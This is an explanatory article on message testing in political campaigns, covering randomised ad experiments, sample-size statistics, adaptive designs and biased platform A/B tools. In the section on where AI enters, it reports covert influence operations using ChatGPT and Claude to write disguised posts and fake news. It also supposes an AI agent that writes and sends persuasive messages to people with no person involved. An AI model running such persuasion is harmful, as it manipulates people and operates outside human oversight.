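# Message testing in AI-assisted political persuasion and influence operations

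## What is message testing, and where does AI enter it?

Message testing means comparing versions of a persuasive message on samples of people to choose which to use. American political campaigns have tested letters, emails, web pages and television ads in randomised experiments since the 2000s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write the versions, talk with recipients and estimate how they will react. Groups that hide who they are can use the same tools, so people who study the misuse of AI now study this routine part of campaigning.

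### A test of four ads

Suppose a campaign has four draft video ads but can afford to broadcast only one. It hires a testing company, which recruits a few thousand people online and asks them background questions, such as their age and party. Software then randomly assigns most of them to watch one of the four ads and the rest to watch a placebo, a public service video unrelated to the election, such as one about texting while driving. Immediately afterwards, everyone rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate, from 0 to 10. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US company Swayable tested ads this way for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with several hundred people per ad.

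To read the result, stretch the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and take the average in each group. Say the placebo viewers average 50, the viewers of ad A average 52 and the viewers of ad B average 50.5 (these numbers are invented). Then

persuasive effect of an ad = average among those who saw the ad − average among those who saw the placebo

which gives 2 points for ad A and half a point for ad B. The placebo viewers are the control group. Without them the 52 would mean nothing, since most of it reflects what people thought of the candidate before they pressed play. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair. It leaves the groups alike on average in age, party, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about, so a gap between them comes either from the ad or from luck. Larger groups leave less room for luck. People who work on websites and email call any experiment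 of this kind, with two or more versions and random assignment, an A/B test.

This one is also a survey experiment, because recruited respondents saw the message and answered questions right away. Survey experiments are cheap and quick, but they overstate the ads' effects. Respondents watch a video that viewers at home might ignore, and they answer before they have had time to forget it or hear the other side. Hewitt and colleagues expect the same ads to have much smaller effects when they air.

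A field experiment avoids this by running the test in people's ordinary surroundings. In the best-known television example, Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign let researchers randomise about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, varied the launch date and volume of television ads across media markets and tracked opinion with a telephone poll. Perry stood 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads ran, but the gain was gone a week later, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. A survey experiment that stopped at the end of the video would not have detected that decline. The Texas test compared amounts of advertising rather than different messages, and Hewitt and colleagues judge it too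 small to have compared messages. Field tests of television ads are so expensive that campaigns mostly use surveys instead.

### Why not just ask people?

Campaigns' older and simpler tools include playing ads to a dozen undecided voters in a room and polling people on which ad they prefer. Both can help campaigns find useful phrases and spot ads that offend people. Neither measures persuasion, because an ad can get high ratings from people who were going to vote for the candidate anyway. Tracking polls, which repeat the same questions day after day, have another weakness. The journalist Sasha Issenberg (2012) pointed out that when a candidate's numbers rise, the campaign cannot tell whether the new television ad caused it, or the new mailing, or neither.

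Asking people directly whether a message changed their minds does not help much either. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct with underage girls made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate, and 29 percent answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, suggest that Moore's supporters used the question to say that they supported him anyway. To check, they ran experiments in which some respondents, chosen at random, could state how much they supported something before answering the question about change. This substantially reduced the exaggerated reports of change. People seem to use such questions to express opinions they already hold, so a campaign that picks its ads from the answers may be picking the ones its own supporters like.

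### Engagement, stated attitude and the vote

Much confusion about message testing comes from failing to distinguish three outcomes. Engagement covers views, clicks, likes, shares and replies. Platforms count it automatically, within minutes and at no cost, which is why so much testing relies on it. But engagement counts don't separate angry replies from grateful ones, and they miss people who change their minds without reacting visibly. Stated attitude is what people tell an interviewer or write in a survey. It costs more to collect and is the usual outcome in serious tests of persuasion.

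A campaign wants votes, but they are the hardest outcome to observe. In the United States, public records show whether a person voted, so experimenters can mail reminders to a random half of a list and check the records after election day. No record shows whom the person voted for, so tests of persuasion nearly always rely on how people say, some time beforehand, that they intend to vote.

Engagement is a suitable measure when the aim is to raise money or collect email addresses, because the click or donation is the goal. But the version that gets the most clicks is not necessarily the most persuasive.

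### From union mailers to 5.9 million ads

In 2007 Democratic-leaning groups set up the Analyst Institute, which, in Issenberg's account, brought randomised trials from medicine and social science into liberal campaigning. Its early work dealt mostly with turnout, for the reason just given. It moved to persuasion in March 2008, when the union federation AFL-CIO wanted to know how best to attack John McCain, the Republican candidate for president. The federation mailed union members in Ohio one of three leaflets: one on McCain's economic policies, one that portrayed him as a copy of President Bush, and one in which a union member, a veteran who looked retired, acknowledged that McCain was a war hero but criticised him on issues affecting working families.

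Interviewers then reached about 1,000 people in each group. About 38 percent of those who got the policy leaflet or the Bush leaflet supported McCain, almost the same as in a control group that got no mail. Among those who got the testimonial from an old union electrician who had served in the navy, 32 percent supported him, 5.6 points below the control group. With groups of a thousand, chance alone produces a gap of two points or more in about one comparison in three, so 5.6 points is hard to explain by chance, though the true effect may well have been smaller. The AFL-CIO made the testimonial leaflet a central part of its mail nationwide.

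A test from 2010 is less convincing. EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women, sent rural independent women in Missouri mail that either only attacked the Republican Senate candidate or compared the two candidates. Across 5,912 interviews, the Democrat did three points better among women sent the negative mail than in the control group, and one point better than among women sent the comparison. EMILY's List chose the negative mail, but a one-point difference could easily be chance in a sample that size. The test gave some reason to send mail but very little reason to prefer one kind.

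Testing spread faster online, where responses are easy to count. In December 2007 Barack Obama's campaign tested four buttons and six images or videos on its website's welcome page, showing each of the 24 combinations to about 13,000 people. Dan Siroker (2010), in *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment*, reports that 11.6 percent of visitors signed up with the best combination, against 8.26 percent with the original page. Staff had favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every still image. The $60 million in the title, an estimate of the extra donations, is less reliable than the sign-up rates. Siroker, who ran the campaign's analytics and later founded a company that sells testing software, assumed that the improvement lasted for the whole campaign and that the extra people gave as much as everyone else, an average of $21 each. People who sign up only because the page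 is better probably give less.

By 2012 Obama's re-election campaign had made this routine. Nearly every day for months, staff sent competing drafts to randomly chosen groups of subscribers, then sent the winner to the rest (MarketingSherpa, 2013). They often tried as many as 18 versions of one email. The subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and brought in more than $2.6 million (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2012). Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics, told the magazine that "we were so bad at predicting what would win" that the staff saw no choice but to keep testing. She also said that winning tricks wore off. Mild swearing did well until readers got used to it, and then the team had to test again.

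The numbers were much larger in 2016, when Donald Trump's campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its Facebook ads and Hillary Clinton's ran 66,000, according to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg obtained and Free Malaysia Today covered in *Trump’s campaign says it was better at Facebook, and Facebook agrees* (2018). The 5.9 million figure overstates how much Trump's campaign learned about persuasion. Its digital director, Brad Parscale, explained in CBS News' *Facebook "embeds," Russia and the Trump campaign's secret weapon* that many versions differed only in a colour or a word, such as "donate" in place of "contribute". The campaign spent $44 million on Facebook between June and November, or about $7.50 per version, which is far too little to find out whether any one version changed a vote. It chose ads by how much engagement they got, and 84 percent of the budget went on ads that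 asked people to do something, like donate. Clicks were a sensible guide for that purpose, but they do not show that the ads won anyone over.

### Open campaigns and influence operations

All of these campaigns were open in the sense that people could know who was trying to persuade them. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. Because the definition depends on concealment rather than content, it covers a group that posts only true statements under invented names but not a candidate's open ad, even if the ad is false and nasty. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, makes the same distinction. It forbids networks that rely on false identities, regardless of their content or ideology.

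*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The accounts were very likely run from Russia. Their users generated posts for a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel and told the model to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. Most of the posts drew few views.

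Even a campaign that operates openly can send messages that most of the public does not see. Facebook began attaching a "paid for by" label to political ads and keeping them in a public archive only in 2018, as PBS Frontline noted in *Brad Parscale, Trump’s 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy “A Gift”* (2018). In 2016, a narrowly targeted ad was visible only to the people who received it and anyone they shared it with. Voters could know who had sent an ad without knowing that their neighbours were getting a different one.

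An open campaign can hire a survey company to ask people how they will vote, while someone working through fake accounts can most easily see likes, views and replies, which are the weakest evidence of persuasion.

### Where AI enters

The most familiar use of AI in message testing is writing variants. The Obama campaign employed about 20 people to write its emails in 2012, and a language model can produce as many drafts in minutes. Higher Ground Labs, in *AI and Political Ad Content*, identified drafting and editing as one of the main uses of AI in politics and ran randomised trials on it; the firm invests in political technology, so it has a stake in the results. Covert operators also use AI to write variants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used the company's model Claude to rewrite the same news stories in opposite political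 directions for different audiences, across some 70 fake news sites. Message testing also requires someone to compare the versions once they are written.

AI can also talk with the people a campaign wants to persuade and answer their objections, which a leaflet cannot do. Testers then compare ways of arguing, whose wording varies from person to person, rather than fixed texts. The transcripts record whether an argument failed and where.

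A third use is predicting reactions before anyone sees the message. Campaigns can prompt language models to respond as particular kinds of voters and test drafts on them. Human experts are weak at making these predictions. Political professionals did no better than members of the public at predicting which of 172 campaign messages would persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). A model would therefore not need to predict very well to be worth consulting, but it would need to predict whether real voters change their minds, and imitating a voter fluently does not prove that it can.

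Finally, AI can decide what to send next. In 2012 people read the results each day and chose the winner. By 2016 Facebook's advertising system was doing some of this, steering ads towards the outcome the advertiser had asked for. An AI agent could read the replies, use them to write new versions and send those out without a person involved. This use matters most of the four for what an operation can learn over time, because it combines the other three. It also makes the choice of outcome more important, because an agent that receives only clicks as feedback will get better at producing clicks.

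When someone deletes an email or ignores a text, the sender loses almost nothing and may learn something. An ordinary campaign uses such lessons within days, on the rest of its own mailing list. A patient operator, or an AI system that keeps its records, might save them for a close election or for one person whose decision counts. It is unclear whether low-stakes failures across many people can serve as practice for an attempt that matters. Showalter's experience offers evidence on both sides, since her team kept finding winners that nobody had predicted, but those winners kept going stale.

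## How many people does it take to find a better message?

A campaign that tests ten ads on 500 people each will usually fail to identify the best one and will badly overestimate the effect of the one it picks. On average, that ad will still be better than one chosen at random. How much better depends on how much the ads' true effects differ, how many people see each ad, and how much people's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the ad.

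### How much luck is in an average

Suppose n people watch an ad and then rate their likelihood of voting for the candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers vary, and the standard deviation, s, measures how widely they scatter around the average. A second group of n people watching the same ad would produce a slightly different average, purely by luck. To see how different, start with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The variances of independent answers add up, so the total of n answers has a variance of n × s². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

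standard error of an average = s/√n

About two times in three, the average is within one standard error of what it would be with an unlimited number of viewers. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of viewers, so halving it takes four times as many viewers.

A persuasive effect is the difference between the ad group's average and the placebo group's average, and chance affects both. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2/n). But chance variation in the placebo group doesn't affect how ads rank against each other if they all share one placebo group, as they did in the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. A placebo group that happens to be unusually favourable lowers every ad's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same.

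The size of s depends on the outcome. For a yes-or-no vote on which people are evenly divided, it is 50 points. Testers can reduce s by asking background questions, such as party and age, before showing the ad, then subtracting the part of each person's response that those answers predict. If the raw ratings had a standard deviation of 40 and the background questions explained three quarters of the variance, s would fall to 20, the value used in the examples below.

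How many people would it take to show that one ad beats another? By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level if luck alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. They also want a good chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80 percent, which they call the test's power. To meet both standards, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 times its standard error: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 to reach it in four tests out of five. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

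people needed per ad ≈ 15.7 × s²/d²

When s is 20, showing that one ad beats another by half a point takes about 25,000 people per ad. At $2.50 per respondent, the price Hewitt and colleagues took from practitioners, the comparison would cost about $125,000. If the outcome were a yes-or-no vote and the tester asked no background questions, the test would take about 157,000 people per ad.

### What the top scorer is really worth

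A campaign that has to run one of ten finished ads can choose the one with the highest test score without proof that it is the best. The value of the test is the average gain from running that ad instead of one chosen at random.

The spread of effects, t, is the standard deviation of the ads' true persuasive effects, which nobody observes directly. The scores vary more than the true effects because each score also contains luck with a variance of s²/n, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(t² + s²/n). If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of k scores should be m(k) standard deviations above the average, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The value of m(k) is 0.56 for two ads, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

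Only part of the top scorer's lead is real. Real differences account for a share t²/(t² + s²/n) of the variance in the scores, and on average the same share of any ad's lead is real. Multiplying the expected lead by this share gives

expected true gain = t × √(t²/(t² + s²/n)) × m(k)

As n grows, the square root approaches 1 and the gain approaches t × m(k). Increasing n can't raise the gain above this limit, because the best of ten similarly persuasive ads is only slightly more persuasive than the rest.

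Suppose a campaign tests ten ads with an average effect of 1.2 points and a spread of 0.5, close to what Hewitt and colleagues estimated for 2020 races below the presidency, and s is still 20. With 500 people per ad, the standard error of each average is 0.89 points, which is larger than the spread the campaign is trying to detect. The winner looks about 1.6 points better than the average ad, with an apparent effect of 2.8. Only 24 percent of that lead is real, so the winner is about 0.4 points better than average and its true effect is about 1.6.

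| People per ad | Standard error of each average | Winner's apparent lead over the average ad | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 25,000 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Testing each ad on ten times as many people, 5,000 per ad, raises the true gain to about 0.7 points. Adding more people beyond that helps very little, since the ceiling for ten ads is 0.77 points.

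With a fixed total of 5,000 viewers, testing more ads adds little to the expected gain at first and then lowers it. The gain is 0.36 points for five ads, 0.38 for ten, 0.34 for twenty and 0.22 for a hundred. With a hundred ads, each gets only 50 viewers, so the scores are almost entirely luck. A language model can write a hundred drafts at almost no cost, so the main limit is the number of people whose reactions the campaign can measure. Showing each draft to 500 people would take 50,000 viewers and raise the expected gain to about 0.6 points.

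The formula treats the true effects as independent draws from a bell curve, so it will underestimate the gain if one ad is far better than all the others. It also assumes the same n and s for every ad. The assumptions most likely to fail are that the people in the test resemble the eventual audience and that the measured effect is the one the campaign wants. Hewitt and colleagues assume that ads' effects shrink by the same proportion between a survey and the field, but write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this. One ad might have a strong effect that fades within an hour while a duller one has an effect that lasts a month, and a survey taken right after the video would favour the first.

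Let r be the correlation between the ads' true effects in the test and their true effects on the outcome that counts. If the t in front of the square root is redefined as the spread of true effects on that second outcome, the expected gain is r times what the formula gives. At r = 0.5 the gain is half as large, and at r = 0 the winner is no better than an ad picked at random, however large the test. A negative r makes testing harmful. Testers who use clicks to choose ads meant to win votes usually don't know r.

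### Gaining without knowing which message is best

In the ten-ad example, the best ad should beat the second best by only about 0.27 points. Establishing a difference that small would take about 87,000 people for each of the two ads. With 500 people per ad, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.3 points, so the top scorer will usually not be the best ad. Choosing the top scorer still gains the campaign 0.38 points, about half of the 0.77 it would gain if it knew which ad was best. This test uses only 2 percent of the people per ad that the campaign would need to establish a half-point difference.

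Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate choosing a version from estimating how good it is, two tasks that this example mixes. They define regret as the true effect of the best version minus the true effect of the chosen one. In the example, the average regret is 0.39 points. Regret depends only on which version the tester picks, so even a large error in estimating the winner's effect does not increase it. In their simulations, when the versions differed in effect, picking the one with the highest average was the best way to keep regret low. More careful methods give a more reliable estimate, but some of them set aside part of the data for estimation, which leaves less for choosing.

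A scientist who wants to publish that message A beats message B needs to test them on tens of thousands of people. A test on a few hundred can still help a campaign manager, a covert operator or an AI agent with a budget, who may only want to send the better message and accept being wrong much of the time. But small tests don't reliably show why a message won, and testers who want to reuse the lesson on another audience or in another year need to know that more than which message won.

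### Tests that change as results come in

The tests so far fixed the groups in advance, but in adaptive testing, early results change which versions later people see. In the simplest form, explore-then-commit, the tester divides part of the audience equally among the versions and gives the highest scorer to everyone else, as Obama's email team did in 2012. This is meant to keep weaker versions from the remaining audience, but the choice is final, so if a weaker version scores highest by luck, everyone else still gets it.

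Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, describe a variant for testers who also want to know how well the winner works. The tester spreads half of the sample across all the versions as a first batch, then shows each person in the second half either the leader from that batch or the control. A large share of the sample therefore goes into comparing the leader with the control. In their simulations, going from one batch to two improved precision the most, and further batches added less.

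Dropping losers is more gradual. With ten ads and 5,000 people, a campaign might show each ad to 250 people, drop the five lowest scorers, and show each survivor to another 500. Each survivor is then tested on 750 people, instead of the 500 it would get if all ten ads split the same 5,000 evenly. With 250 viewers per ad in the first round, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a good ad will fairly often be dropped by chance. The ads that survive in its place are rarely much worse.

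Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, never drops a version outright. It is easiest to follow with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone signs a petition:

1. For each version, the software counts successes and failures, starting both counts at one so that no version has an advantage.
2. The counts determine a curve of plausible success rates for each version. The curve is wide when few people have seen the version and narrows as results accumulate.
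3. The software draws one random value from each curve and notes which version came out highest. Repeating this thousands of times gives the probability that each version is the best.
4. It assigns the next batch of people in proportion to those probabilities, adds their results to the counts, and starts again from the second step.

If 12 of 50 people signed after version A and 8 of 50 after version B, A has roughly an 83 percent chance of being better. The software would then show A to about 83 of the next 100 people and B to the other 17, which still gives B a chance to recover. The expected number of people who see an inferior version grows only with the logarithm of the total number of people, whereas under a fixed split it grows in direct proportion. That makes the method attractive when the test audience is also the real audience.

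Offer-Westort and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a fixed equal split by simulating tests of nine versions on 1,000 people, in ten batches of 100. They ran each scenario 10,000 times and counted how often each method picked the truly best version.

| True success rates | Fixed split picks the best | Thompson sampling picks the best |
|---|---|---|
| One version at 20%, eight at 10% | 90.9% | 96.8% |
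| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 18.0% | 19.3% |

Political ads look most like the bottom row, where the best version leads by one percentage point on an outcome with a standard deviation of about 30, or 0.03 standard deviations. In the ten-ad example, the spread is 0.5 points on an outcome with a standard deviation of 20, or 0.025 standard deviations. With differences that small and a thousand people, both methods do only somewhat better than a blind guess, which would be right 11 percent of the time. Adaptive testing would outperform the other method with a far larger audience, or with an outcome on which versions differ a lot, as they sometimes do for sign-ups and donations.

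The same paper reports a real test of ballot wording on 1,000 people recruited online. Each person read one of ten proposals to raise the minimum wage and one of eight "right-to-work" proposals, which limit unions' power to require membership or fees, and said whether they would vote for them. One right-to-work wording, which opened with the protection of "life, liberty, or property", took an early lead. The software assigned 721 people to it, and it finished with a 91 percent probability of being the best. The minimum-wage wordings were nearly all popular, and the leader finished with a probability of only 22 percent. The researchers then simulated the minimum-wage test, treating the observed results as the truth. The adaptive design chose the best wording 47 percent of the time. The fixed design did so about 36 percent of the time, according to *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design*,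 which slightly corrects the article's figure.

Ordinary Thompson sampling makes persuasion harder to measure. The control group usually does worse than the messages, so the software stops sending people to it and the tester loses the baseline. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore designed a version that keeps the control group about as large as the leading group. They tested it on five ways of getting partisans to answer factual questions about the economy correctly. Among Republicans, the chance to win a gift card raised accuracy by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with about 2.5 for a fixed design of the same size. Among Democrats, several methods worked about equally well, so the software kept spreading people across them and the gain from adapting was smaller.

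Researchers are also extending these methods to messages built from interchangeable parts, where the combinations soon outnumber the participants. *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg, 2026) presents an adaptive design for surveys that vary several features at once, when the effect of one feature may depend on the others. A language model could easily write such combinations, for example the same appeal with different speakers, issues and tones.

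### Delay and drift

Every adaptive method needs the results of one batch before it can assign the next. Clicks arrive within seconds, but if the outcome is what people think a week later, ten batches take at least ten weeks. If the outcome is the vote, the results arrive when the campaign is over. Testers in a hurry therefore adapt to quick reactions, such as clicks. If these are a poor guide to lasting reactions, the software will assign more people to the wrong version than a fixed test would.

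Drift is harder to notice. Suppose two ads are equally good, and 100 people see each on the first day. About half of each group supports the candidate, but ad A has a slight lead by chance, so on the second day the software shows A to 180 people and B to 20. Overnight, bad news cuts support to 40 percent in both groups. If first-day support is rounded to 50 percent for both ads, A's average over the two days is 43.6 percent and B's is 48.3. B appears almost five points better, although the ads are equally good, because most of A's viewers answered after the bad news.

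If support rises instead of falling, the bias favours the early leader. EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, suggests two precautions in *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*. The tester can assign some people in every period by a fixed split. The tester can also weight each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of seeing that version, so that the 20 people who saw B on the second day count for as much as the 180 who saw A. Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise, because they then depend heavily on a few people's answers. Election campaigns are especially prone to drift. Offer-Westort and colleagues use a candidate's declining popularity as their example of a problem for future designs to handle.

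### Why winners disappoint

In the ten-ad example, the winner scored 2.8 points, but its true effect was 1.6. This gap is called the winner's curse: the ad with the highest score tends to be both fairly good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next audience. It happens even in well-designed tests that aren't adaptive. For example, if two versions each succeed half the time and each is shown to one person, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The better-looking version therefore has an average success rate of 75 percent in the test, although its true rate is 50 percent.

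The winner's curse is worst when differences are small and samples are modest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which deals with online A/B tests, notes that the exaggeration typically grows as the data get noisier and as the threshold a result must meet gets stricter, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Because of the threshold effect, a tester who tries to be careful by reporting only statistically significant winners reports the most exaggerated ones.

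Testers can repeat the test on new people, which works but costs at least as much as the first test. They can also multiply the winner's lead by the share that is probably real, which is 24 percent in the example with 500 people per ad. If every version has the same number of viewers, this shrinks all the leads by the same proportion, so it improves the forecast without changing which version wins. A third method, cross-fitting, uses half of the people to choose a winner and the other half to measure it, then swaps the halves. Berman and colleagues found that no method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate when versions were nearly alike, while uncorrected scores did best when the differences were large.

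Adaptive tests can also make versions look worse than they are. A version that starts badly by chance gets few further viewers, so there are too few later results to correct its low average. In a small worked example by Offer-Westort and colleagues, two versions with a true success rate of 50 percent each have an expected measured rate of about 46 percent.

None of this does much harm to someone who only has to choose a message. It matters when the score informs a later decision, such as whether the winner justifies buying more airtime, and when outsiders read about the results. Persuasion firms or covert operators who report the effect of their best message out of fifty have probably overstated it, even if they report their test results honestly.

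### False discoveries and early stopping

People who test many versions will find differences that aren't there. Ten identical ads make 45 pairs, and a tester who compares every pair at the 5 percent level should expect about two "significant" differences from luck alone. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2021) examined 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial website-testing platform. It estimated that 18 to 25 percent of results significant at the 5 percent level were false discoveries, meaning that the change had no effect. At the looser 10 percent level, the figure was 28 to 37 percent.

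With a 5 percent significance threshold, more than 5 percent of the winners can be false, because the proportion also depends on how many of the tested changes have a real effect. Berman and Van den Bulte estimate that about 70 percent had no effect. In 1,000 tests, that would be 700 changes, and luck would make 35 of them look significant. If the tests detected half of the 300 real effects, or 150, then 35 of the 185 significant results, or 19 percent, would be false. With enough power to detect all 300, about 10 percent would still be false.

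Checking the results during a test and stopping when they look good makes this worse. The measured difference between two identical versions rises and falls by chance as people come in, so a tester who checks often has more chances to see it when it is large. Someone who checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first difference significant at the 5 percent level will declare a winner in about 19 percent of tests of identical versions. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) looked for this habit in 2,101 commercial experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. Another version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), reports that about 73 percent of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90 percent confidence. Among tests stopped in this way, the share of false discoveries rose from 33 to 40 percent.

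A campaign that acts on a false discovery, replacing one ad with another that is exactly as good, directly loses only the expense of switching. The larger loss comes from ending the search too soon. Berman, Pekelis and their co-authors estimate this loss at 1.95 percent in lift, the improvement a better version would have brought, assuming that experimenters stop looking once they believe they have a winner.

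False winners also cause problems for an operator or an AI system that keeps a record of what worked. If one in five of the recorded successes is false, and nothing shows which, the record could still be useful on average. But new messages that imitate a false winner gain nothing from doing so, and a system that treats each past success as settled will never find that out. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* recommends that analysts consider two-stage tests with several versions. In *Statistical inference in two-stage online controlled experiments with treatment selection and validation*, Deng, Li and Guo (2014) work out the statistics for a design whose first stage picks a candidate from many and whose second stage checks it.

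### When the platform picks the audience

Everything above assumes that people are randomly assigned to see one version or the other, but the A/B testing tools that Facebook, Google and other platforms offer advertisers only partly randomise who sees each ad. The platform randomly splits users into two groups, one eligible to see ad A and the other ad B. Within each group, its delivery algorithm then favours people it expects to respond to that group's ad. The two ads therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery, and the comparison mixes the effect of the message with the effect of the audience.

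Showing the ads to different audiences can reverse the result. Suppose enthusiasts click on ad A 10 percent of the time and on ad B 9 percent, while everyone else clicks on A 2 percent of the time and on B 1 percent. Ad A is better for both groups. But if the algorithm shows A to an audience with 20 percent enthusiasts and B to one with 60 percent, A gets a click rate of 3.6 percent and B gets 5.8 percent. The advertiser wrongly concludes that B is the better ad, and a larger test would only increase the advertiser's confidence in that conclusion.

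Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented divergent delivery in a recruiting campaign for the City of Detroit. They ran 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, which reached 96,150 people aged 18 to 40, and set no limits on gender. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for patrol officers with a man in the foreground. An advertiser could correct for these modest gender gaps, but the algorithm also uses information about users that the platform does not report, so the advertiser cannot check whether the audiences match in other respects. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, likewise warn marketing researchers that these tools do not assign ads to consumers truly at random.

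Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), a team of Meta staff and academics, have since measured this problem in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on demographics, activity and the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user. In 22 percent of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. They found almost no such gaps in 3,204 "lift" tests, which compare people who may see a campaign with a random group from whom the platform withholds it. A lift test is therefore a sound way to learn whether an ad affected the people it reached. But Braun and Schwartz point out that it doesn't solve the problem of comparing two ads, because each ad's lift is measured on its own audience.

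The two papers disagree more about whether the facts matter than about the facts themselves. Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because an advertiser who will run the winning ad through the same algorithm wants to know how the ad and the algorithm perform together. They are right about that advertiser, who can benefit from the test without understanding it. But the result is a poor guide to which words persuade people, and an advertiser who uses the winning message on television, in email or on another platform loses the algorithm's contribution.

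Burtch and colleagues also show that the imbalance shrinks when advertisers keep every setting except the ad identical and ask the platform to reach as many people as possible. Among tests with matching goals, audiences, budgets and bids, 14.4 percent of comparisons exceeded the threshold when the goal was an action such as a purchase, and 5.1 percent when it was awareness. The researchers found no clear sign of imbalance under the strictest conditions, but only three of the 181,890 tests met those conditions, and a search over a longer period found 17 more. So nearly all advertisers who use the tool are testing a message and an audience together.

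## How much do political campaigns gain from testing?

In the most detailed simulations, a US Senate campaign that tests its ads wins roughly 30 to 60 percent more votes from the same advertising budget. A gain that large would matter because federal and gubernatorial campaigns spent more than $5 billion on television and radio ads in 2024, and another $1.3 billion on Meta and Google, according to *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026). But the simulations assume that ads which do better in a survey also do better when the campaign runs them, and field experiments have not settled whether they do.

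### An archive of 617 ads

The simulations come from Hewitt and colleagues, who analysed 146 survey experiments that 51 campaigns commissioned from Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and every ad either promoted a Democrat or attacked a Republican. The researchers had every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran, whatever its result. Collections of published tests are less trustworthy, because campaigns hide their failures (and sometimes their successes, so opponents can't copy them) and academics often don't write up tests that found no effect.

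The researchers estimated the spread of the ads' effects by taking the variation in the ads' scores and subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce. All figures in this table are percentage points of vote choice.

| Races | Average effect | Spread of effects (95% interval) | Spread within one experiment | Expected gain from testing ten ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.0) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
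| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 (0 to 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last column applies the previous section's formula to the spread within one experiment, with 500 people per ad and a standard deviation of 20. (The article's text rounds the 2018 spread to 1.5, but its table gives 1.42.)

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of ad effects is 0.51 times the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation better than average is about 50 percent more persuasive. Testing was more useful in some elections than in others. For vote choice, the ratio was about 0.63 in 2018 but only 0.40 in both groups of 2020 races. A campaign also has to choose among its own ads, so the spread within a single experiment is more relevant, and it was a little smaller. In the 2020 races below the presidency, that spread was not statistically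 distinguishable from zero.

A campaign in 2018 thus had several times as much to gain from a test as one in 2020. Part of the difference may be because the 2018 data include some primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. Grow Progress, another company that sells ad testing, also reports that effects in its 2024 tests were larger and more varied in lower-profile races. Its *Building a Downballot Testing Plan* attributes this to voters knowing less about the candidates and more often being undecided. The company has an interest in persuading small campaigns to test, but its results are consistent with the older ones.

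In most of the surveys, Swayable kept no record of people who quit after seeing a video, so an ad that drove away its critics would look more effective than it was. The company's engineers reconstructed these records for 22 of the 2020 experiments. About 4 percent of people had quit, and quitting depended significantly on the video in only one of the experiments. In 2018, placebo viewers chose "no opinion" more often than ad viewers did, perhaps because they had never heard of the candidate. That could distort the average effect, but it should matter much less for the differences between ads.

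### Winning ads without winning rules

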